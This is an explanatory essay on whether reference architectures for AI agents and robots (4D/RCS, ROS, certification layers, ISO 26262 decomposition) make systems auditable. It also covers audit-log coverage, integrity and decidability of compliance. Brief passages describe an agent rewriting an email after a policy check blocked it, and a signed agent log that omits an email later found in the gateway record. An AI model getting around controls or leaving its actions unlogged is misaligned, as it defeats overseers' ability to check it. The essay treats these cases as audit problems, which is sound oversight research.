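# Could Standard Reference Architectures for Agents Make AI Systems Auditable?

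## What is a reference architecture, and what does an auditor need from a system?

A reference architecture is a published, shared way of dividing a type of system into parts, which specifies what each part does and how the parts interface. Engineers have written them for military robots, business software and, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a trained model, now usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending an email. When such an action does harm, someone outside the system must work out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who is responsible. A common architecture might make that work easier, because the investigator would know which parts to expect and what each was supposed to do. How much easier depends on what the architecture specifies and what an auditor needs to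 find.

### Architectures, modules and systems without them

*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) is a design that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for the software of unmanned military vehicles. It defines an architecture as the structure that organises components, their relationships and the principles of design, including "the assignment of functions to subsystems and the specification of the interfaces between subsystems". A *reference model architecture* must also define and model every entity, relationship and piece of information involved in exchanges among and within subsystems. For example, an architecture might assign route planning to one component and wheel control to another, while a reference model architecture would also have to define the command that passes between them.

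Later documents mostly use the shorter term, reference architecture. In *Reference Architecture Foundation for Service Oriented Architecture Version 1.0* (2012), a specification from the software standards consortium OASIS, a reference model explains the concepts of a field, and a reference architecture adds what is needed to implement them but is not tied to any particular product. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares an agent's reference architecture to a building plan, which shows how the components relate but leaves construction details open. Two systems can therefore follow the same reference architecture without sharing any code.

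Nobody has yet settled on one way to divide an agent system into parts, though AWS, Microsoft and Google have each published architectural guidance. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) reduces 11 research, industry and technical sources to ten responsibilities, including coordinating the work, calling the model, supplying company knowledge and running tools. It separates the part that decides an email should go out from the part that checks the authority for it and sends it, a boundary that matters a good deal for auditing. The paper warns that this separation is logical and becomes a security boundary only where the two parts have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains.

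*Decomposition* means dividing a system's work among separate parts. A *module* is a part with a stated duty that exchanges information with other parts only through defined interfaces. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional design for self-driving cars, in which a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The object list and the forecasts are *intermediate representations*, meaning information passed or displayed between input and action. If the car hits a cyclist, an inspector who has the stored messages can check whether the cyclist was on the object list. If the cyclist is missing, the inspector would suspect the perception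 module first, and otherwise would turn to the later stages.

ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989, had no such parts. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes a neural network that took in a 30-by-32 camera image and an 8-by-32 laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units and produced a steering direction. No engineer assigned any hidden unit to find the edge of the road. If ALVINN had driven into a ditch, the inspector would have had the two input images, 29 numbers and a steering command. ALVINN was an *end-to-end learned system*, which developers train as a whole from input to action, without parts whose meaning they fixed in advance.

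Kapse lists easier fault-finding among the strengths of modular designs, based on a literature review rather than measurements of inspectors at work. Kapse also notes that errors spread between modules. If the perception module misreads a traffic light, the planning module will produce a bad path even when it works as designed, so the module with the visibly wrong output may not be the faulty one. The distinction between modular and end-to-end designs has also blurred. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many recent systems under that name keep structured intermediate representations and train them together towards the final driving plan.

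An office agent combines modular software with an end-to-end learned language model, which decides what to write and to whom. In the design of Yu and colleagues, the model chooses the next step and does the inference, while conventional software handles access control, information retrieval and the execution of actions.

### Four things a standard can fix

People who propose "standard architectures" for agents may mean quite different things. A standard can specify a system's internal parts, its interfaces, the records it keeps, or the process for developing it.

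*4D/RCS* is a standard for internal parts. It prescribes the functions inside every control unit of the vehicle, such as sensory processing and world modelling, and the connections between them. A builder who replaced these parts with one large neural network would no longer be following the standard, even if the vehicle drove well.

A standard for interfaces fixes only what crosses a boundary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how AI applications reach outside tools and information, and a second protocol, A2A, covers exchanges between independent agents. Yu and colleagues observe that such specifications do not by themselves settle how to organise the wider set of responsibilities. An agent can send perfectly formed MCP requests whether ten modules or a single model produced them. (*4D/RCS* fixes interfaces too, but as part of its division of the inside.)

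Records are a third matter. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, lists named fields for logging an agent's operations in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. When one program invokes an agent, the log entry must include the type of operation and the model's provider, and should include the agent's name and version where these are available. The messages given to the model are optional, so a log that follows the conventions may contain none of the text the agent was working from. The conventions apply to agents of any internal design and are still under development. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, but as Zhao, Li and colleagues point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

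Finally, a standard can govern the development process by specifying who reviews a design, what tests come before release, and who signs off. One example is SMACTR, an internal audit procedure for AI developers that Raji and colleagues published in 2020. Evidence about the process lets an auditor judge whether a team worked carefully, but it cannot show what the finished system did on a particular occasion.

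An agent that meets one kind of standard may not meet the others. An agent with clearly separated components may keep no log, while a single opaque model may send email through a server that keeps an excellent one. Showing that agents need better records therefore does not by itself justify prescribing their internal parts. The case for a compulsory architecture also has to show what those parts would add.

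### What an auditor has to recover

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that are often confused. *Accountability* is the goal of being able to determine whether a system followed the rules and to assign responsibility if it didn't. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. *Auditing* means using the evidence to reconstruct what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. A company can pay for a lot of auditing and learn little if its system lacks auditability, and sometimes good records go unread.

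Their running example is an office agent. It reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. A day later the recipient complains that the message gave away details that should have stayed private. For Nian and colleagues a defensible audit of this event ends in a verdict with five elements, written

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ the finding on compliance, $r$ the responsible component or chain of responsibility, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that protects the evidence. The stored evidence from which the auditor works is the *audit record*.

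| Element | Question | What the auditor must recover about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Action ($s$) | What happened? | The sending, with recipient, text and attachments; the earlier query and the data it returned |
| Context ($c$) | In what circumstances? | Earlier drafts, blocked attempts, retries, approvals |
| Compliance ($\nu$) | Did the action keep a stated rule? | The rule in force that day and every fact on which it turns |
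| Responsible party ($r$) | Who or what stood behind the action? | The chain from the mail tool back to the person who set the task |
| Integrity ($\sigma$) | Can an outsider trust the record? | Evidence that nobody altered the entries afterwards |

Each element can fail even when the others do not. For the action, Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from fidelity, the average share of necessary fields kept for the recorded actions. A log that lists every tool call but keeps only the tool's name out of five necessary fields has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 0.2. The auditor of the office agent would learn from this log that an email was sent, but nothing about its contents.

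Context changes the meaning of a fully recorded action. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the text, and a person approved the second version. From a log that shows only the customer query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether this was an ordinary task or a retry that got around a control. Such gaps are also hard to measure. Nian and colleagues concede that their metric for context cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded.

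Responsibility usually runs along a *delegation chain*, the sequence of people, agents and tools through which authority for an action passed. The employee's agent might hand the task to a second agent, which picks an add-on from another company, and the add-on might then call an outside service. A log may hold only that last call, which shows the immediate executor but not the rest of the chain.

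All the other requirements depend on integrity, because an editable log is weak evidence. Nian and colleagues grade integrity in four steps: no protection; append-only storage; hash-chaining, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain; and digital signatures that a third party can verify. Even a signed log can be incomplete, as Zhao and colleagues, from the same research group, show with a constructed case. An agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. An auditor can use signatures to detect changes to logged entries, but not to detect events that were never logged, so finding the fourth email required a second record that the agent did not write.

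Nian and colleagues argue informally for exactly these five elements, deriving them from the form of the verdict, and don't prove that the list is complete. They also haven't fully audited a deployed system this way, and they give no guidance on how much coverage or fidelity is enough. Still, the scheme usefully turns a vague complaint about "black boxes" into specific items that are either in the record or missing from it.

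### When a rule cannot be checked

Compliance depends more than the other elements on what designers choose to record before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues consider only *structural* rules here, which a machine can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking such a rule $\pi$ against an audit record $\mathcal{L}$ gives one of three results: comply, violate, or $\bot$, which means the record is not enough to decide.

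Their proposition concerns the third result. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that the rule requires. If some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from the records of all the steps that could help decide the rule, including any approval steps, then $\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$. The proof is short. Deciding the rule requires every field in $F_\pi$, and the record as a whole lacks one, so the rule is undecidable.

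The office agent, for example, may send an external email only after a person has approved that email. To check this rule, an auditor needs to know the recipient, when the email was sent, who approved it and when. The company's log has columns for time, tool, arguments and output, but none for approvals. The auditor finds an email sent at 15:40 but can't tell whether an employee read the draft and clicked "approve" at 15:38 or nobody looked at it. The log would be identical in both cases, so the auditor could not justify a finding of either "comply" or "violate". More entries with the same columns would not help. Zhao and colleagues prove that when a claim holds in one possible history and fails in another, and both leave identical records, a sound method must answer "undecidable".

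If the system has an approval column, and the record is complete for the period but holds no approval for this email, the auditor can find a violation. If a storage migration lost that hour of the record, the question is undecidable again, and the loss becomes a separate finding. The column must also record the kind of approval the company's rule requires. In the constructed case, the rule requires a grant from the company's authorization server, which issues permissions. One email has a logged click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window but no grant that covers it, so it broke the rule.

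Nian and colleagues say that the proposition "is not a deep result", and it depends mostly on what counts as "required". Some rules offer more than one way to comply. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, work with a privacy rule that lets a hospital send out health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. Once an auditor has established the first condition, the consent field is no longer needed. Their method marks each fact in the log as true, false or unknown, settles as much of the rule as it can, and returns the remainder as a smaller rule to check when more information arrives. This gives the auditor a more detailed result than "undecidable", though the answer is the same for the approval rule, where the missing fact is the only one in doubt.

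Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses on transmitting information in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. They estimated that software could automatically check every elementary condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in 24 others. The rest depend more on matters that need human judgement, such as what a hospital believed or what was feasible.

The same problem arises with the office agent. The recipient complained that the email disclosed something it should not have, and the rule "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" depends on what the email means. Nian and colleagues say their framework cannot decide such rules. If the log has the right fields, software can establish whether a person approved the email, but someone has to read the text to judge whether it disclosed too much, so the log must also keep the text.

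### Finding a decision and answering for it

An auditor can check the approval rule without knowing how the agent works inside. A gateway log and a record of grants are enough, whether the agent is one model or twenty modules. To explain why the customer's data ended up in the email, however, the auditor has to look inside the agent. The retrieval component may have returned too many records, the model may have misread the task, or an add-on may have inserted the data. Identifying the part and the step that caused a failure is called *failure attribution*. A standard set of internal parts could plausibly help with this by giving the auditor known places to look.

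Success at this would still leave open who is responsible. Nian and colleagues treat attribution as separate from the check on compliance, and the responsibility element of their verdict recovers a chain of participants that shows who passed authority to whom but does not rank them by blame. Suppose the investigator proves that the retrieval component returned a whole customer file where one line would have done. The supplier who wrote the component, the administrator who gave it access to the whole file, and the employee who approved the email after reading only its subject line were all involved, and the technical finding does not establish which of them is to blame. Zhao and colleagues likewise hold that even a complete set of records leaves open what the approver understood and who bears legal responsibility.

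It can also be clear who is responsible for a failure when no one knows which part of the system caused it. A contract may make the company responsible to its customers for every email its agent sends. The customer then knows on the first day whom to hold responsible, even if the engineers never find out which part of the agent put the data in the email.

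## What do robot reference architectures let an inspector see?

Robotics engineers divided machines into parts with stated duties long before language-model agents existed. NIST's Real-time Control System (RCS) dates from the mid-1970s, and the *4D/RCS* vehicle design is one of its later versions. *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994) describes how the division grew finer. RCS-1 ran a robot arm by computing a response to every combination of command, internal state and sensor feedback. RCS-2 added a separate component for processing sensor data. RCS-3 added a model of the surroundings and an interface for a human operator, and RCS-4 added an explicit component for weighing costs, benefits and risks. An inspector of the first arm could have compared its commands with its sensor readings. From RCS-3 on, the inspector could also check what model of its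 surroundings the machine was using.

### Inside one node

A 4D/RCS vehicle contains many copies of one unit, the *node*, which does four jobs. *Sensory processing* identifies objects and events in sensor signals, partly by comparing measurements with the node's predictions. *World modelling* keeps a best estimate of the surroundings, in maps, images and lists of objects, and simulates the results of proposed plans. *Value judgment* scores those results for cost, risk and benefit. *Behaviour generation* draws up plans, selects the best one and sends commands to the nodes below.

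Suppose such a vehicle drives into a ditch. If the ditch never appeared on the map, the inspector would start with sensory processing and world modelling. If the map showed the ditch but value judgment gave the route across it a good score, the scoring was wrong. If the route scored badly and the vehicle took it anyway, the fault lies in behaviour generation.

An inspector can even take apart a single steering command. Each node follows its plan but also corrects for deviations from it, and Albus and colleagues write the linear version of this as

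$$u = u_{ff} + G\,(x^* - x_d)$$

where $u$ is the command, $u_{ff}$ the part that comes from the plan, $x_d$ the desired state, $x^*$ the state that the world model predicts, and $G$ the strength of the correction. Say the vehicle is changing lanes. The plan calls for 2 degrees of left steering and a position 1 metre to the left of the old path, while the world model puts the vehicle only 0.7 metres to the left. With $G$ at −10 degrees per metre, the correction is −10 × (0.7 − 1) = 3 degrees, and the vehicle steers 5 degrees left. If a roadside camera shows that it had already moved the full metre, the plan was sound, and the extra 3 degrees came from a wrong position in the world model.

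The next step is to find the module that supplied the wrong position. *A Real-Time Control System Methodology for Developing Intelligent Control Systems* (Quintero and Barbera, 1992) lets any number of modules read a given item in the shared memory but only one write it, so only that module can have written a false value. If it worked correctly from bad inputs, the inspector repeats the search with the modules that wrote those inputs.

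### A chain of command

The nodes form a hierarchy. Each takes commands from one node above it and issues commands to the nodes below. Higher nodes cover more ground and plan further ahead, in less detail. Albus and colleagues give these figures for a notional army battalion:

| Level | What it coordinates | Plans ahead | Replans about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Single actuators | 50 ms | 5 ms |
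| Primitive | Groups of actuators | 500 ms | 50 ms |
| Subsystem | One subsystem, such as driving | 5 s | 500 ms |
| Vehicle | All subsystems of a vehicle | 1 min | 5 s |
| Section | Several vehicles | 10 min | 1 min |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 h | 5 min |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 h | 25 min |
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 h | 2 h |

An inspector can use the horizons to decide roughly where to begin. A half-second swerve probably started in the lowest three levels, while a vehicle that drove up the wrong valley for an hour was more likely following a bad plan from the platoon level.

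Robot reference architectures also affect how long the evidence lasts. According to Albus, sensory processing at each level covers about as much of the past as the planner covers of the future, so the servo level retains only tens of milliseconds of data. Modules built by the rules of Quintero and Barbera always use the latest data and keep no queue of older values. By the time an inspector arrives after an accident, the fast levels have overwritten the relevant values, unless a recorder copied them as they arose. Albus and colleagues list record keeping among the features common to all nodes, alongside timing and debugging.

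A person can inspect the hierarchy while it runs. Through the operator interface, a soldier can display the maps and state variables of any node, halt the vehicle, change its priorities or authorise the use of a weapon. Quintero and Barbera add that an operator can never bypass the chain of command, and must ask the module with authority over that part of the machine to issue the command. The brakes therefore take orders from only one source at a time, even when a person intervenes, and the system always has a record of its own state when the person hands back control.

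NIST deliberately gave each node the responsibilities and priorities typical of a military unit at its level, so that the software maps directly onto the army organisation that will use the vehicles. Albus and colleagues write that the resulting architecture is "understandable and intuitive for the human commander" and fits easily into battlefield displays and simulations. They had commanders in the field in mind, but the design also helps investigators afterwards. An investigator who knows each node's duties can see when a node has acted outside them, as a platoon node would if it set the angle of one vehicle's wheels.

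Two features of the design make the chain harder to follow. A vehicle may lose radio contact with its superiors, so it carries its own copies of the section, platoon and company nodes, which estimate what those superiors would have ordered. A command labelled "platoon" may therefore come from a platoon leader or from the vehicle's own software, and the difference matters a great deal in deciding who is responsible. The hierarchy can also change during operation. Albus and colleagues describe unmanned aircraft that pass from a base flight controller to a route controller and then to a combat controller. An investigator would need the organisation chart for the minute of the accident, which might differ from the one in the manual.

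### Passing the vehicle in front

In *RCS*, Albus, Barbera and Schlenoff work through one ordinary driving decision, which shows how detailed such a record could be. Human analysts use driving manuals, traffic codes and experts' accounts of many situations on the road to break "go to the post office" down into smaller and smaller commands, such as passing the vehicle in front. A module carries out that command with a *state table*, a short list of rules. Only the rules for the current state can apply.

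| Current state | Situation | New state | Command sent down |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | New plan | S1 | Follow lane |
| S1 | Conditions good to pass | S2 | Change to left lane |
| S2 | In passing lane | S3 | Follow lane |
| S3 | Clear of passed vehicle | S4 | Change to right lane |
| S4 | Returned to lane | S0 (done) | Follow lane |

Nearly all the difficulty lies in "conditions good to pass". The analysts break it down into more than 30 named conditions, or *world states*, most of them grouped by questions such as whether passing is legal, whether the weather and road allow it, and what oncoming traffic and the vehicles ahead and behind are doing. One of the legal conditions is that the passing zone has no railway crossing. Under that condition, the analysts list the objects the sensors must look for: the X-shaped crossing sign, lights, gate, tracks and train.

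Now suppose the car pulls out on a 75 km/h road and reaches a railway crossing while still in the left lane. The log shows that the module moved from S1 to S2 when "conditions good to pass" became true. "Legal to pass" was also true, and so was "no railway crossing in passing zone", although there was a crossing 180 metres ahead. The inspector can now look for what produced that wrong value. If the crossing sign is missing from the list of objects, the sensors or sensory processing failed to pick it up. Albus and colleagues estimate that the passing zone on such a road could easily be 200 metres or more, and the sensors have to recognise the sign from that far away, so the inspector can also check whether they had the resolution to do so. If the sign is on the list at the right distance, the inspector can check the length of the zone next. A computed zone of 150 metres would have left the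 crossing out, and that length may depend on a setting for how aggressively the car drives.

The log could also show "no railway crossing in passing zone" as false and "conditions good to pass" as true. In that case, the car detected the crossing, and the fault lies in how the module combined the conditions.

In their published example, Albus and colleagues identify the world states but not the functions that weigh them, and they call how best to represent those functions an open research question. Sometimes no single value will be wrong. For example, the function might return "good to pass" when the oncoming car is rather far away, the road is a little wet, and the driving style is set to brisk. An inspector would see every input and the answer, but the architecture doesn't specify what the answer should have been. RCS also lets builders choose how to implement the parts, and its designers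 mention neural networks as one possibility. A learned function would have named inputs and a named output, but the computation between them would be as opaque as in any other network.

The log also leaves out conditions that nobody thought to list. The published list covers pedestrians, cyclists, postal vans, toll booths and tailgaters, but no animals. If the car hit a deer while passing, every recorded value could be correct, and the fault would be in the list, which people wrote at design time. The inspector would find it by noticing that the log had no column for animals. The office agent's log had the same kind of gap, a missing approval column, though the car's system recorded far more.

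### Shared messages without shared duties

The Robot Operating System (ROS) takes a much looser approach. It is open-source software for connecting a robot's programs. Each running program is called a *node*, but it need not do any of the four jobs of an RCS node. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called *topics*. Each topic has a message type, which fixes the fields in its messages. A camera node might publish images on one topic while a detection node reads them and publishes a list of obstacles on another.

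Shared conventions let an inspector interpret the numbers in the messages. *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* (Foote and Purvis, 2010) standardises units and axes because inconsistent ones cause integration problems and software bugs. It specifies metric units and axes that point forward, left and up, so a recorded speed of 12 means 12 metres per second, and a positive sideways position means left. An inspector who didn't know this might misread which side of the robot an obstacle was on. Robotics is too varied for the conventions to be compulsory for all ROS software, but developers who depart from them should justify and document the choice.

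Open Robotics' *Coordinate Frames for Mobile Platforms* standardises the frames of reference in which a robot's position is expressed. One standard value gives the robot's position as estimated from its own motion, such as the turning of its wheels. Another gives the correction that the robot's localisation software adds after comparing its surroundings with a map. If a warehouse robot hits a shelf, and the log shows smooth wheel estimates but a 40-centimetre jump in the correction two seconds earlier, the inspector has good reason to suspect the localisation software. The standard separates the two values so that developers can combine and reuse each other's components, and the benefit to the inspector is a side effect.

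ROS tools can record the messages on chosen topics, with their times, and play them back later. Unlike with a printed log, an engineer can feed the recorded images to the detection node alone, see whether it misses the shelf again, and repeat the run with a corrected version. The recorded images don't change when the new version steers differently, so the engineer can test what the node would have detected but not how the drive would have ended. The recording also omits values that a node didn't publish and topics that nobody chose to record. ROS allows users to remap topic names at run time, so the names in the log may not match those in the source code, and an investigator who compares the two needs the start-up settings too.

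The larger limitation is that ROS, like MCP, specifies how parts communicate but not what they must do. If a developer put one large neural network in a single node that reads camera images and publishes wheel speeds, a recording would give an inspector about as much information as ALVINN's inspector had. A ROS recording is detailed where the developer has chosen to split the robot into many small nodes that exchange meaningful messages.

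### Layers that a certifier can check separately

NIST and ROS both had builders and operators in mind. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, start instead from the needs of a certifier, an independent body that determines whether a system complies with regulations. They argue that such a body sometimes has to know why a system did something as well as what it did. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding briefly seemed the best way to avoid a crash. The speedometer reading is the same in both cases. (The law may not care about the difference: German law at the time did not allow speeding even in a life-threatening situation.)

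*Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) proposes three layers. The *reactions* layer handles fast, low-level control. The *rules* layer holds explicit descriptions of required behaviour for normal situations. The *principles* layer is used when something unexpected happens and no rule fits, or when following a rule would do more harm than breaking it. In the paper's drone example, the autopilot keeps the drone stable and on course, the rules layer contains the rules of the air, and the principles layer covers emergencies. For instance, if a drone is about to crash and would come down on people inside its permitted area, it should cross the boundary into empty land and tell air traffic control.

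Each layer suits different methods of checking. Engineers can analyse an autopilot with the mathematics of continuous control and test it in simulation. For the upper layers, Fisher and colleagues want a *rational agent*, a decision-making program written in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. Because these are explicit symbols, a certifier can use *model checking*, in which software explores every state that a model of the program can reach and either confirms that a property always holds or returns a step-by-step counterexample. An example of such a property is "whenever the agent believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on, it intends to turn right". A certifier could check the drone's priorities in the same way if the component represents its reasoning explicitly, whereas simulated flights would show only how the drone chose in the situations simulated.

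This is a stronger guarantee than anything in RCS or ROS, but it depends on the agent's beliefs being true. Suppose a car has been verified never to exceed what it believes is the speed limit. It misreads a sign, stores a limit of 80 km/h where the real one is 50, and drives at 75. The proof still holds even though the car is speeding. An investigator with a log of the agent's beliefs would find the false limit quickly, which would be harder with an opaque system. But the error arose in perception, which the certifier's proof doesn't cover.

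Inspection also depends on precise written rules. Current regulations rely heavily on human common sense. For example, examiners don't test whether a candidate for a pilot's licence knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, because they assume any person would. Fisher and colleagues suggest identifying what examiners test and what they assume, and turning both into explicit requirements for the software.

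The proposal is called a framework rather than an architecture, partly because a system's software may not be divided into the same three layers. That makes it easier to apply to existing designs. But the argument for verification depends on the decision-making program being a separate component whose beliefs and goals a certifier can read. Describing a single neural network in terms of the three layers does not produce anything a model checker can use.

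### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks of MIT argued against dividing a robot by function in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985). If perception, modelling, planning and action form a chain, the robot can do nothing until every link works. Brooks instead built robots from layers, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next wanders, and the next explores. Higher layers can override lower ones, an arrangement known as *subsumption*. Brooks later argued that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to divide it into the right pieces or know the right interfaces between them. He also saw no need for a central model of the surroundings, since "the world is its own best model".

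If Brooks is right, standardizing a robot's internal parts may lock in a bad guess about what those parts should be. Subsumption would also leave an inspector with less to read. The robot's log might show the sensor readings and which layer was in control, but no list of objects to compare with what was on the street.

NIST combined the two approaches. Albus and colleagues object that purely reactive robots neither merge sensor data over time nor use prior knowledge, which limits them to simpler behaviour, but every 4D/RCS node contains a fast reactive loop as well as a planner. In the *RCS* paper they concede part of Brooks's case, noting that a fly speeds around a cluttered bookcase without collisions and surely without describing the bookcase in logical propositions. Their world model therefore includes images and maps as well as symbols. They conclude that 4D/RCS is in many ways a "superset"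 of subsumption and several other architectures.

The hybrid design addresses the complaint that planning is too slow. It doesn't show that sensory processing, world modelling, value judgment and behaviour generation are the right parts to divide a system into, and claiming to include the rival design doesn't test the hybrid against it. For auditing, though, it is enough that the recorded values really drove the action, even if the parts don't match the true structure of intelligence. Albus points out that RCS-1 closely resembled subsumption, except that RCS selects a behaviour beforehand, through goals expressed in commands, while subsumption selects it afterwards, when one layer overrides another. That difference helps an inspector because a command sent beforehand leaves a record of what the machine was supposed to be doing.

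Reactive loops weaken this advantage somewhat. In the later versions of RCS, a node that detects an emergency starts a prepared recovery routine within a single control cycle, before the planners have a new plan. The plan in force at the time would not explain the resulting swerve, so the log of a hybrid system has to show whether a plan or a reactive loop produced each command.

Quintero and Barbera consider another alternative to hierarchy, in which agents of equal standing bargain over shared resources. They compare this to a parliament, which may be fair but tends to be slow and unpredictable. Small changes in the inputs can produce large and unexpected changes in behaviour, and it is hard to verify everything such a system might do. They would allow bargaining, but only inside a hierarchy that limits its effects.

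### How good is the evidence?

There is little evidence that any of this improves audits. NIST's documents do prioritize human understanding. Quintero and Barbera list it as their first aim, ahead of efficient software, because engineers must be able to maintain a system for years after its original developers leave. That is close to what an auditor needs, but it is an aim rather than a demonstrated result. The other stated benefits are mostly integration, cheaper development through reuse, and the ability to upgrade one component at a time. Albus also cautions that the architecture only gives engineers a framework for stating the hard problems and defining their interfaces, and that much remains unsolved.

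*Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development* (Albus and Barbera, 2006) reports that in 2002 and 2003 NIST and the Army Research Laboratory tested autonomous driving technology from the programme for which 4D/RCS was developed. The tests showed that the technology had reached Technology Readiness Level 6, which means a prototype had been demonstrated in a relevant environment. A vehicle can pass such a test without anyone having to work out why it failed, so the tests are weak evidence that the architecture makes failures easier to investigate. Adoption is weak evidence too. Quintero and Barbera admitted in 1992 that industry had been slow to take up RCS. A draft Army standard later listed 4D/RCS as mandatory for robotic systems, but a mandate is little evidence that investigations improved.

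The case for ROS is more practical, because engineers can reproduce some faults by replaying a recording. But its conventions, too, were written to help developers combine software. Fisher and colleagues' case studies in seven domains show that their framework can describe many kinds of system, but not whether it helps certifiers make better decisions.

A simple experiment could test whether an RCS-style record helps investigators find faults. Researchers could plant known faults in a robot, give one group of investigators the full record and another only the sensor data and final commands, and compare how often and how quickly each group found the cause. A third group should get a detailed log from a robot with a different internal structure. Otherwise, the experiment could not separate the benefit of the architecture from the benefit of keeping good records.

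## How does ISO 26262 divide a safety duty, and can learned parts be divided the same way?

Carmakers also divide safety work among separate parts. Their main safety standard, the international standard ISO 26262, covers *functional safety* in road vehicles, meaning protection against hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. NIST told robot builders which parts to include, whereas ISO 26262 lets carmakers choose the parts but requires them to show in writing how those parts keep people safe. An auditor therefore has an argument to check, but the system's layout may be unfamiliar each time.

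### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers start with the whole car. They define a function, such as automatic emergency braking, and list the ways it could malfunction. For example, the car might brake at full force on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. They then rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that situation, and how well the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings set an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A to D. A hazard with the worst rating on all three scales gets D, the strictest level. A hazard that falls below A is rated QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary careful development is enough. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that the level determines how rigorous the analysis, design and verification must be.

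Suppose the false braking is rated ASIL D. The engineers address this hazard with a top-level requirement, called a *safety goal*, that the car must not brake hard when nothing is in its way. They derive more detailed requirements from this goal and allocate each one, with its ASIL, to a part of the car. An auditor should then be able to trace a range check in the software back to a requirement, a goal and a hazard, and trace the hazard forward to the range check and its test report.

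### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Developing every part to level D is costly, so the standard allows *ASIL decomposition*. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe it as breaking a safety requirement into redundant ones, each of which achieves the safety goal by itself. If engineers allocate these to sufficiently independent parts, each part may carry a lower ASIL. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, an online guide, lists the options for a level D requirement:

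| Split | What each part carries |
|---|---|
| C + A | A demanding requirement on one part and a light one on the other |
| B + B | Equal requirements on both |
| D + QM | The whole safety duty on one part and none on the other |

Engineers keep the original level in brackets. They may develop a requirement marked B(D) to level B because a second requirement covers the same level D goal, so an auditor who sees the mark knows to look for that other requirement.

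In the braking example, a primary function requests full braking when it detects an obstacle within stopping distance. A monitor sits between this function and the brakes and passes the request on only if its own radar also detects an obstacle there. The engineers give each part a B(D) requirement: the primary function must not request full braking on a clear road, and the monitor must block such a request. The car brakes falsely only if both parts fail together. If a software bug makes the primary function request braking for no reason, the monitor blocks the request. If the monitor is stuck passing every request, the car still won't brake falsely unless the primary function makes a false request.

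The same arrangement makes the opposite hazard, failing to brake, more likely. When a child runs into the road, the car can now fail to brake because the primary function doesn't detect the child or because the monitor wrongly blocks the braking request. "The car must brake for obstacles" is a separate safety goal with its own ASIL, and the B + B split does not help meet it. An auditor who sees "redundant braking channels" in a document should ask which hazard the redundancy protects against.

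*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, explains that decomposition concerns *systematic* failures and is not meant to lower the ASIL of hardware for random failures. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs until someone changes the design. ASIL B is a grade of rigour for preventing such mistakes and has no failure probability attached to it. The standard doesn't justify decomposition by multiplying probabilities, although *Delegation Risk Framework* explains it that way, with two level B parts that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ giving 10⁻⁸, roughly level D. *ASIL Decomposition* also reports that companies have applied decomposition in some ways that don't fit the standard's intent, so an auditor shouldn't accept the label B(D) without checking the reasoning behind it.

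### Independence and freedom from interference

The split is valid only if the two parts are independent. Otherwise, as Sari and Reuss state, both requirements keep the original ASIL, and engineers must develop both parts to level D.

exida, a company that certifies safety systems, sets out the definitions from the standard's 2011 edition. A *cascading failure* is a failure of one part that makes another part fail. A *common cause failure* is a single event that makes several parts fail. *Freedom from interference* means that no cascading failure between the parts violates a safety goal. *Independence* is the stronger property, because it also excludes common cause failures that violate a safety goal.

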